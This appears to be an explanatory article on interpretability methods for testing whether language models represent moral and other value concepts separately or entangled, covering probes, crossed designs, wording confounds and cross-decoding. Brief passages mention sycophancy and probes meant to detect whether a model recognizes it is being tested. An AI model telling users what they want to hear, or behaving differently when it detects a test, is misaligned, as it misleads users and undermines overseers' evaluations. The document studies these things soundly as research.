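# Testing whether a model's value concepts are factorized or entangled

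## What it means for value concepts to be factorized or entangled

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In the process, it forms internal representations of what the text is about. Some of these represent normative concepts, which carry an evaluation or a norm, such as wrongness, unfairness or dishonesty. A concept is, roughly, factorized if the network represents it the same way whatever else varies. For example, moral wrongness would have the same form in well-written and badly written sentences, and in sad and cheerful ones. A concept is entangled if its representation is mixed up with those of other concepts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a moral concept from a model's internals without reading something else by mistake, or to change that concept without changing others.

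### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each sentence can be represented by such a point, so we can study the model's concepts by looking at how the points are arranged.

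A direction is a line in this space along which a concept varies. To estimate the direction of moral value, a researcher can run the model on many sentences about good acts and many about bad ones, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) find moral directions this way in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and scale each to length 1. The inner product of a new sentence's activation with such a direction measures how far the sentence lies along it.

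The procedure relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, an activation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each concept, each multiplied by the strength of that concept in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the hypothesis and many counterexamples, and concludes that it is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. We therefore can't assume that value concepts combine in this way, and a large part of the tests' purpose is to find out whether they do.

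A probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. It has one weight for each number in the activation, and a threshold. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and classifies the sentence as morally good if the total exceeds the threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains that these probes do not affect the model's training and measure only how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer. Neuroscientists train the same kind of classifier on the firing rates of neurons and call it a linear decoder.

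### Two concepts and four cases

Take sentences that vary in two ways, in moral value and in grammatical value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote such sentences for their study of moral, grammatical and economic value, among them these four:

| Moral value (m) | Grammatical value (g) | Sentence | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | a + b + c |
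| +1 | −1 | I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | a − b − c |
| −1 | +1 | I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | −a + b − c |
| −1 | −1 | I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patients. | −a − b + c |

Each row is one condition, that is, one combination of values. The last column follows from a simple model of the activation x:

x = m·a + g·b + mg·c + noise

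The vector a is the direction of moral value, and b is the direction of grammatical value. The product mg is +1 when the two values agree and −1 when they differ, so c is the interaction of the two concepts, the part of the activation that depends on their combination and not on either value alone. The noise is everything else that differs among sentences, such as topic and length. Let a and b have length 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension.

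In the factorized case, a and b are perpendicular and c is zero, so the four condition means sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. In the overlapping case, c is still zero, but the cosine of the angle between a and b is 0.6 (an angle of 53 degrees), and the square becomes a rhombus. The means for good grammatical and bad ungrammatical sentences move apart to a distance of 3.6, while the other two means move closer together, to a distance of 1.8. In the distorted case, a, b and c are all perpendicular and c has length 0.5, which lifts two opposite corners of the square out of its plane and pushes the other two down. In the unabstract case, c is still perpendicular to a and b but has length 1. All four means are then 2.8 apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the arrangement no longer groups the two morally good conditions together.

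Similar shapes appear in neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) describe four possible arrangements of four conditions before analyzing recordings from monkeys. They call the format of a variable abstract when a decoder trained on only some of the conditions also works in the others. Their random arrangement corresponds to the unabstract case, since random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart. Their square corresponds to the factorized case, and their distorted square to the distorted case. Their clustered arrangement would result if b and c were zero, so that the sentences formed two clusters by moral value and no probe could read the grammar. None of our four cases is clustered, because b always has length 1. Their four arrangements don't include the rhombus, but they note that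 a decoder can fail in new conditions when the points form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle.

There is some reason to expect networks to learn the factorized form, because it needs fewer dimensions. Two binary concepts need three dimensions if their four combinations form a tetrahedron, but only two if they form a square. Ten binary concepts need 1,023 dimensions if every combination gets its own corner, but only ten if each concept gets its own direction. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial sequences produced jointly by five hidden processes. Tracking every combination would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately took 10. The activations settled at about 10 dimensions when the processes were independent. When the processes were dependent, the models still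 started with the separate form, although it was less accurate, and added dimensions later. It is hard to say how far this carries over to value concepts, because the values in a sentence of ordinary text are seldom independent of one another.

### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers use "entangled" for at least three things. One is overlapping directions, where a and b are not perpendicular, so a sentence that moves along one also moves along the other. Some overlap is probably unavoidable. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis that models encode many more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions can at best be nearly perpendicular, though a cosine of 0.6 is much more overlap than that.

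Two concepts interact when c is not zero, which means that the value of one changes how the network codes the other. The difference between good and bad acts points along a + c among grammatical sentences and along a − c among ungrammatical ones. These two directions are 53 degrees apart in the distorted case. In the unabstract case they are 90 degrees apart, so learning how moral value is coded in grammatical sentences reveals nothing about how it is coded in ungrammatical ones. The overlapping case also has a 53-degree angle, but that angle is between the directions of two different concepts, not two versions of the same concept.

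Two concepts are causally coupled if changing one inside the model changes what the model does with the other. The equation for x cannot show this, because coupling depends on what later layers do with x. Suppose the activations form a perfect square, but a later layer computes its grammar rating from the position along b plus a little of the position along a. Pushing the activation along a then changes the grammar rating, even though the two directions neither overlap nor interact. Conversely, if a and b overlap but the later layer computes the rating from the position along the part of b that is perpendicular to a, the same push does not change the grammar rating.

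Overlap does make coupling more likely. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and colleagues (2026) calculate the side effects of a change when later layers read each concept along its own direction. In such a model, a push of one unit along a shifts the reading of grammar by 0.6. They also prove an upper limit on the average gap between the effect of a change and that of a perfectly isolated change. The limit rises with the squared cosines between the directions, so it guarantees small side effects when the overlap is small, but it doesn't show that large overlap causes large ones.

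In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that concepts can also be factorized in one sense and entangled in another in practice. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations of two small models into features. Features are directions that the autoencoder, a second network, learns so that a few of them at a time add up to each activation. Most features tracked only one concept. Turning up two features at once had almost exactly the summed effect of turning up each alone, so their effects barely interacted. But turning up a single feature regularly affected several concepts, as measured by probes on the last layer. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others.

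### What an accurate probe leaves open

A probe for moral value can be accurate even if the model has no separate concept of morality, as the four cases show. Suppose a probe is trained on sentences from all four conditions. In the factorized case, its accuracy can reach at most 97.7 percent, because each class mean lies two standard deviations of noise from the boundary. The maximum is the same in the distorted and unabstract cases, because a is perpendicular to b and c in both, so a probe that points along a is unaffected by either. In the overlapping case, the maximum is about 95 percent. No one could tell from a single accuracy in this range which of the four cases had produced it.

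The probe's weights don't help much either. In the overlapping case, a moral probe that pointed straight along a would also pick up the grammatical signal and reach only 89 percent accuracy. The best moral probe points about 28 degrees away from a, on the side opposite b, which cancels most of that signal. The best grammar probe is tilted the other way, so the cosine between the two probes' weights is about −0.3, even though the cosine between the concepts' directions is +0.6. The weights are even less certain with real activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions.

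A probe cannot show causal coupling, because it cannot even establish that the model uses the information it detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a test of this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study ranked activation features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's behaviour responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe, and 1 percent for random features. The probe alone could not have distinguished the first two groups.

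### Why value concepts are a special case

All of this applies equally to concepts such as colour and size. Value concepts raise further difficulties, most obviously that the word "good" covers several kinds of value. A good deed, a good meal and a good sentence have little in common except that we praise them. Cho and colleagues suspect that a network trained on text that often uses this one word for all of them will tend to represent the different kinds of good similarly.

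Moral text also mixes several properties. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the example of an unfinished prompt, "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The prompt has a moral topic, contains the word "morally", and needs a next word that judges an action. A component of the model that responds to the prompt could be responding to any of these.

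It is also a sad prompt, and most descriptions of moral wrongs are unpleasant to read. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional framing shifted models' ratings of moral acceptability. Compassion raised the ratings, but so did remorse, a negative emotion. Emotional tone and moral value are therefore distinct in these models, though one influences the other. If unpleasantness goes along with wrongness in the researcher's chosen sentences, the difference between the two averages contains the direction of moral value plus some of the direction of emotional tone, and the researcher cannot tell from the result how much of the difference comes from tone.

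People disagree about how many moral concepts there are. Moral Foundations Theory, a pluralist account, distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Theory of Dyadic Morality holds that moral judgments largely reduce to perceived harm by one person to another. If someone sells a team's plans to a rival, a pluralist can say that this is wrong as a betrayal, whether or not anybody suffers. On the harm-based account, people condemn it to the extent that they see a victim. Yu and colleagues compare the two accounts and describe the evidence from human subjects as graded. They report that studies often recover several moral dimensions, but that these dimensions correlate, and that brain imaging finds overlapping activity in which the different concerns still leave distinguishable patterns.

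Applied to activations, the harm-based account suggests that all wrongs lie along a single direction, and pluralism suggests several. Yu and colleagues therefore count separable directions in a model as support for pluralism, but these directions seem compatible with the harm-based account too. Its defenders can accept that people and models can tell betrayal from cruelty, because the dispute is about what makes both wrong. Liga and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 models, which used a shared mechanism for different kinds of verdict but could still tell the kinds apart. The study compared moral norms with norms of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that influenced the moral verdict contributed about equally to the other verdicts. When prompted to name the standard at stake, the models still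 agreed with human annotators 81 to 92 percent of the time.

The choice of theory also affects what counts as a fault. If unfairness and cruelty are both forms of harm, a cosine of 0.6 between their directions may reflect what the two concepts share. If they are separate foundations, the same cosine looks more like a confusion. Moral and grammatical value are a good pair to start with because they avoid this difficulty. No moral theory treats a misplaced verb as a moral wrong, and human ratings of the two kinds of value were practically uncorrelated on Cho and colleagues' sentences.

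## Building test material in which the concepts vary independently

Because value concepts rarely vary on their own in ordinary text, researchers write or select test sentences in which they do.

### Defining the concepts and checking them with people

A researcher first has to define what counts as an instance of each concept. Liga and colleagues call a pair of phrases moral if the two phrases differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, as in comforting or mocking a crying child. Their non-moral normative pairs have the same form. Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, for example, is a matter of prudence. Their descriptive pairs don't concern anyone's conduct. It also helps to describe each concept only in terms of what differs between the sentences. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) compares moral questions about rules with moral questions about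 outcomes, but avoids the terms "deontological" and "utilitarian" because they imply commitments that the questions don't test.

People then have to confirm that the concepts vary independently in the actual sentences. Liga and colleagues asked five annotators to rate 242 pairs without telling them which category each pair belonged to. The annotators said which version was better and scored from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended answer and category, and if its median moral rating was at least 2 for a moral pair or at most 1 for any other. Among the 227 pairs they kept, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative ones. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Cho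 and colleagues instead had separate groups of people rate the moral and grammatical value of their sentences.

Some concepts are hard to vary independently. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tried to change which group an online comment mentions while keeping its toxicity fixed, for example by replacing terms for Muslims or gay people with terms for Christians or straight people. Two language models judged the swaps, and both accepted only 13 percent in this direction and 29 percent in the reverse. Swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed, as in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. This problem is likely to be common with value concepts, because whether an act is wrong depends partly on who did what to whom.

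### Crossing the concepts

In a crossed design, every combination of the concepts occurs equally often. The equation x = m·a + g·b + mg·c + noise shows why this matters. Suppose that moral value m and grammatical value g agree in a share p of the sentences. Half the difference between the average activations of morally good and morally bad sentences is then

a + (2p − 1)·b

If every good sentence is grammatical and every bad one ungrammatical, p is 1 and the estimated moral direction is a + b, which weights grammar as heavily as morality. At p = 0.9 it is a + 0.8b. The grammatical part vanishes only at p = 0.5, the crossed design.

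Klein measured how much of this contamination probes pick up. In one setting, Klein trained many linear probes on activations of Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a restaurant review described good service, regardless of the food, and then edited only what the reviewers wrote about the food. When food and service agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews, the edits moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, even among probes that were statistically tied for the best accuracy. With balanced training reviews, the shift for such probes was 2 to 28 percent.

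The correlation in the training set seems to matter more than any correlation in the language at large. In product reviews, first-person writing is almost unrelated to positive sentiment. But when Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together 90 percent of the time, the probes picked up first-person writing at least as much as negation, which is more common in negative reviews in general.

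Balancing the data removes b from the estimate of a's direction but cannot make the directions for a and b perpendicular. In the restaurant reviews, the food and service directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and this overlap roughly predicted how far food edits still moved reviews along a direction that Klein had estimated from balanced data.

### Matching wording and length

Even in a crossed design, each concept can bring its own vocabulary, sentence length or layout. Liga and colleagues matched these closely. The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same total number of tokens in all 14 models, and the moral and other normative pairs use the same four sentence templates. Each phrase appears both before "is morally" and before plain "is", so that the researchers can separate the effect of the topic from that of the word. (*How Language Models Organize and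 Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes another option, which is to contrast each moral sentence with its own matched neutral twin.)

A single word in a prompt can matter more than the topic. Liga and colleagues found 91 features in Llama-3.2-1B that distinguished moral prompts, which ended in "morally", from neutral ones, which ended in phrases such as "is typically". The average activation of these features was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the endings, the average fell to 0.007 on the moral prompts and rose to 0.096 on the neutral ones, which shows that the features were mostly detecting the word "morally".

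The last token deserves particular care, because many researchers take the activation there. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and ended every sentence with a period so that the last token was always the same. Without the period, the truth of a sentence was slightly readable even from the input embeddings, before the model had computed anything. The AUROC there was 0.534. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

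### Holding out phrasings

Researchers normally test a probe on sentences that they left out of its training. If those sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences, the probe can succeed by recognizing the template. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore leaves entire types of scenario out of training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) leaves out all texts from a given source group.

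A probe that works on questions from a new source can still fail when questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and then trained probes to tell their activations apart. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Response length alone gave 0.49 to 0.52, so length did not explain the result. In four of the five models, the probes also worked almost perfectly on questions from a second benchmark. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the original kind of question, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

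### Shi's study of rules and consequences

Shi's study crosses the framing of moral questions (whether they appeal to a rule or to consequences) with their polarity (whether the right verdict is permissive or prohibitive). The scenarios come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, which are collections of moral judgments. A typical rule question begins "Given the social rule that", followed by the norm, and asks whether the action is acceptable. The typical consequence question is "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"

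The dataset has 1,452 examples. Of these, 720 are for training, 240 for validation and 240 for testing, with equal numbers in each of the four conditions. Another 220 are legal questions not used in the reported results, and 32 are new items that Shi wrote by hand, using wording that does not appear in the sources. The conditions are not balanced within each source, so a probe can partly predict the framing by detecting which source a scenario came from, as Shi acknowledges.

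Shi trained one probe for framing and one for polarity on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and used each probe's weights as a direction. Positions along the framing direction correlated with framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and with polarity at no more than 0.03. Positions along the polarity direction correlated with polarity at 0.86 to 0.91. The correlation between the two positions was never stronger than 0.04. Shi concludes that the models represent the two properties along separate directions rather than on a single scale of strictness.

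To see whether the framing direction transfers across sources, Shi trained the probe without one source at a time and tested it on the missing one. In Qwen, accuracy was 1.000 on Social Chemistry, 1.000 on the commonsense part of ETHICS and 0.900 on Moral Stories, but only 0.517 on the deontology part of ETHICS. The deontology questions open with "Given that" and an excuse in both framings, so the probe failed where the usual difference in wording was smallest. Shi notes that the direction learned without this source still had a cosine of 0.835 with the one learned from all the data, but this is weak evidence because the two directions were learned from mostly the same examples.

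The new items point the same way:

| Classifier of framing | Accuracy on benchmark test items | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 (19 of 32) |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 (16 of 32) |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 (14 of 32) |
| Hand-written keyword matcher | 0.879 | 0.750 (24 of 32) |

On the benchmark, counting words worked as well as reading the activations. On the 32 new items, the probe got three more right than the better of the two word-count classifiers and five fewer than the keyword matcher. Random guessing would get 19 or more right about one time in five. Shi claims only a modest advantage over word statistics, but 32 items are too few to establish even that.

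Shi also steered Qwen by adding a direction to its activations while it ran. The score was the log probability of words like "acceptable" and "yes" minus that of words like "unacceptable" and "no". Adding the framing direction at layer 10 raised the score by 2.0 on permissive rule questions and 2.9 on prohibitive ones. Subtracting it lowered the score on consequence questions by 0.6 and 1.4, respectively. At a lower strength, the direction moved the score more than twice as far as either of two random directions. In ten pairs of the new items, a rule question and a consequence question about the same scenario have opposite right answers. Steering raised accuracy on the ten rule questions from 0.4 to 0.7 and changed none of the answers to the consequence questions.

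The steering results are hard to interpret. When Shi repeated the steering at ten layers, the reported shift for permissive rule questions at layer 10 was −1.1, although the main experiment used the same direction and strength and gave +2.0. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the model does not depend on them alone. If a push along the framing direction changes the verdict, framing and verdict are causally coupled. The results therefore show that the direction can influence behaviour, but they are no evidence that the two concepts are causally independent.

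### What the near-zero correlations establish

Balanced training itself leads a probe to ignore the other variable. When framing and polarity are uncorrelated, polarity does not help predict framing. Any weight the probe gives to polarity only adds errors, so training reduces that weight. Even in the overlapping case, the best moral probe's score correlates with grammatical value at only about 0.15.

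Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. Shi computed the correlations on the 720 training examples, in which framing and polarity are exactly uncorrelated. A score that correlates almost perfectly with one of two uncorrelated labels can correlate only weakly with the other. In Mistral, the score's correlation with framing was 0.978, so its correlation with polarity could not have exceeded 0.21, however the activations were arranged.

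More importantly, correlations can be near zero even when the interaction is strong. In the unabstract case, the four condition means form a tetrahedron, and a probe trained on all four conditions points along a. Its score has a correlation of 0.89 with moral value and zero with grammatical value, which is almost exactly what Shi found for framing and polarity in Qwen. The factorized case gives the same two correlations. Training a probe only on grammatical sentences would distinguish the two cases, because in the unabstract case the probe would point along a + c and do no better than guessing on ungrammatical sentences.

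Vicidomini's sentences show that this can happen in a real model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction estimated from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415. Since these directions are a + c and a − c, a negative cosine means that the interaction c is longer than a. Yet a direction estimated from both kinds of sentence had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones. Someone who looked only at that balanced direction could conclude that the model codes truth the same way with and without negation.

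Testing each probe across the other concept would settle whether Shi's framing and polarity concepts are factorized. This means training the framing probe on permissive items and testing it on prohibitive ones, then doing the reverse, and doing the same for polarity across the two framings. Shi's paper, including its appendices, reports no such test, although the data would allow it, with 360 permissive training examples and 120 prohibitive test examples. Without this test, the study supports the claim that a direction separates the framings, but not the claim that the model encodes framing the same way whatever the verdict. The test would also need rewritten items, because the benchmark's permissive and prohibitive questions share the templates that reveal the framing.

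### When the probe reads the format of the task

A probe can score perfectly by detecting wording and format instead of the concept of interest. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each in deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, and the activations formed three well-separated clusters. But each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so the deductive problems were also the only ones from LogiQA. The abductive problems also had two answer options, while the others had four.

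Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations whatever the source, the number of options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where guessing gives 33.3. The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format. Because source and kind of reasoning coincide perfectly, removing the source also removes any average difference between the kinds of reasoning, so the fall to chance was almost guaranteed. They concede that the procedure may have removed real signal, and suggest leaving the source out of the regression next time. The study does establish that 100 percent accuracy was no evidence of separate reasoning modes, because the design could not distinguish them from benchmarks.

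Several controls can catch this kind of mistake. The easiest is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained one on word counts to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe in one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 in another. The choice of text features matters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried predicting whether a prompt was unsafe from its words, word pairs, short character sequences or length, and used the character sequences as the baseline because they worked best. *Represented but misread* adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the input embeddings.

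A keyword matcher is a useful complement, because a word-count classifier can use only words from its training texts. Shi's matcher did worse than the word-count classifiers on the benchmark but better than everything else on the new items. A researcher who had run only the word-count classifiers would have judged the probe more favourably.

Shuffling the labels checks for a different problem, a flaw in the procedure that lets a probe score above chance even when trained on random labels. Vicidomini repeated the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including the choice of the best layer, and got an average AUROC of 0.588 on one set of sentences, so a score of 0.6 with the real labels would have meant very little there. But shuffling cannot reveal a confound in the wording, because it breaks the label's link to the wording as well as its link to the concept. Zolfaghari's probes passed this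 control, scoring 0.495 to 0.500 on shuffled labels, and still failed on paraphrases.

Rewriting the items is the most direct check. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is facing a test or an ordinary user. These probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from casual chat. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B with the two matched for length, then rewrote the chat requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

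Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of context and format, and the error on rewritten requests dropped to 7.2 percent. However, all of the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and none of the test items did, so the second probe may have learned to recognize that collection. The model that did the rewriting also sometimes filled in answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the first probe had classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, which made its dependence on format look smaller than it was.

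## Testing whether a probe for one kind of value also reads another

The simplest check for overlap between two value concepts is cross-decoding, in which a researcher trains a probe on one kind of value and tests it on the other, using sentences that vary independently in both. If a probe trained to tell good deeds from bad ones also tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, either the model represents the two kinds of value in partly the same way or the two sets of sentences share some other difference.

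### Procedure and possible results

To compare moral and grammatical value, the researcher trains a probe to separate good deeds from bad ones, using only grammatical sentences, and applies it to sentences about morally neutral acts, half of them ungrammatical. Then the researcher does the reverse, training on grammar and testing on morality. Each probe also has to work on new sentences of its own kind, because a probe that can't detect moral value can't show whether moral and grammatical value are entangled. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of the method's use in brain imaging, describes accuracy within a domain as a "soft ceiling" on accuracy across domains.

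AUROC is a safer measure than accuracy here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A threshold that suits moral sentences may fall above or below the scores of all the neutral ones. The probe then puts every neutral sentence in the same class and gets 50 percent right, even if it scores every grammatical sentence above every ungrammatical one.

An AUROC well above 0.5 means the direction learned for one concept also separates the other. A score near 0.5 suggests the two directions are close to perpendicular. If the score is well below 0.5, the probe ranks the sentences backwards, for instance giving ungrammatical sentences the higher moral scores. The concepts still overlap then, but the cosine between their directions is negative.

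A score near 0.5 can also reflect a weak test. Kaplan and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people performed or watched the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors. One classifier could identify performed gestures from activity in one part of the parietal cortex, and another could identify watched ones, but neither could identify the other kind. The region might contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for doing and seeing. However, transfer did appear there in a later study of actions, which used a different method to choose voxels (the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures).

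The choice of training sentences matters at least as much. In the overlapping case of the four-case model, where the directions a and b have a cosine of 0.6, a moral probe trained only on grammatical sentences points along a. It classifies the grammar of morally neutral sentences with 88 percent accuracy. A moral probe trained on all four conditions tilts away from b, so it classifies the grammar of the same activations with only 62 percent accuracy. A researcher who wants to find out whether the concepts overlap should therefore hold grammar constant while training the moral probe. Training on all four conditions shows whether a probe can avoid the overlap.

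### Why a probe might transfer

A probe can transfer successfully because of a shared confound, even without a shared code. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of people who see and hear two objects, one of which always attracts more attention. A classifier trained on responses to seeing the objects could then tell which one a person was hearing just by detecting the level of attention.

*Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a confound of this sort, though in a comparison of brain activity rather than in cross-decoding. The researchers scanned 22 people to see whether moral disgust engages the same brain systems as core disgust, such as the disgust feces provoke. The activity overlapped because the moral stories also contained physically disgusting things, not because they described moral violations. Sentences for a language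 model can easily have the same confound, since many vivid descriptions of wrongdoing involve blood or dirt.

A third possibility is that the probe transfers because both concepts lead to the same response. Suppose each prompt asks for a rating and the researcher takes the activation just before the answer. Good deeds and well-formed sentences both call for a high number, so the probe could be detecting that the model is about to give one. Reversing the scale for one concept would reveal this, because the probe's ranking would then reverse too.

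### Shared value codes in the brain

In monkeys, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and reward learning, seems to encode quite different kinds of value in the same way. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* (2021) reviews recordings made while monkeys looked at pictures of other monkeys' faces. Amygdala neurons encoded the social rank of the monkey in the picture in the same way as the reward value of non-social stimuli. Neurons in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex did not encode rank this way. Monkeys probably learn rank from experience, so the amygdala may attach a learned value to a companion much as it does to an object. Another possibility is that the neurons respond to arousal, which both high-ranking faces and rewards may cause.

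*Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019) also found that the same amygdala neurons tracked an object's value whether a monkey had learned it from its own choices or from watching a partner choose. One neuron responded strongly while an object had a high value for the partner, and less after the experimenters reversed the reward probabilities without warning. When the animals switched roles, the neuron continued to track value during the recorded monkey's own choices.

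Other brain regions encode similar variables separately. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* (2022), another review, reports that in the ventral striatum, a region important for processing reward, the cells that respond to a face's rank overlap little with the cells that respond to a liquid reward. Whether rank and reward share a code therefore depends on the brain region. In a language model, whether two kinds of value share a code may likewise depend on the layer.

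Evidence on kinds of moral wrong is harder to interpret. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* cites imaging work by Parkinson and colleagues as evidence that different brain networks process harm and dishonesty. But when its own experiment was combined with earlier ones on harm, the effects of pictures of disgusted faces on people's behaviour were statistically indistinguishable between the two domains. The paper proposes that disgust acts late in moral decision-making, after the separate processing. If so, harm and dishonesty have different codes but share a later stage, and whether a decoder trained on one works on the other could depend on which stage it measures.

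### When transfer works better in one direction

Cross-decoding often gives different results in its two directions, and some neuroscientists have based theories on this difference. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) describes a study in which a classifier trained on brain responses to digits could recognize the same quantities shown as dots, but one trained on dots failed on digits. The researchers who ran that study took this as support for a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also learn to respond to digits.

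Kaplan and colleagues thought that noise might matter too, but left open whether it is better to train on the cleaner or the noisier data. They recommend reporting results for both directions, so that researchers can't report only the better one. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck settled the question for simulated data. They created two artificial brain regions of 900 voxels each, 392 of which responded differently to two conditions. The two regions had the same response pattern and differed only in the amount of noise. Each dataset had 16 trials per condition.

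When the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, a classifier trained on the noisier data and tested on the cleaner data was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained and tested the other way round. This happened because training averages out some of the noise over many trials, while each test trial keeps all of its own. Accuracy also differed between the two directions when the informative voxels in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, even with equal noise. A difference between the two directions of transfer is therefore weak evidence about how either concept is organized, unless the signals are equally strong.

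### Moral, grammatical and economic value in model ratings

The most thorough comparison of different kinds of value in language models is by Cho and colleagues. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from attacking a crowd to donating a kidney, and wrote each in four versions, from no grammatical errors to four or more, for a total of 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they left the grammar intact and added a morally irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe in another. People rated the first set for morality and grammar, with about 41 raters per sentence for each, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.05. In the second set, retail prices served as the true values, and their correlation with moral value was also 0.05.

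The researchers then asked 31 models to rate the sentences from −10 to 10, ten at a time, in 100 rounds. The models judged morality well. Their moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's, and at most 0.09 with people's grammar ratings. Their ratings of grammar and price were often less accurate, as these examples show:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices (log) |
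|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

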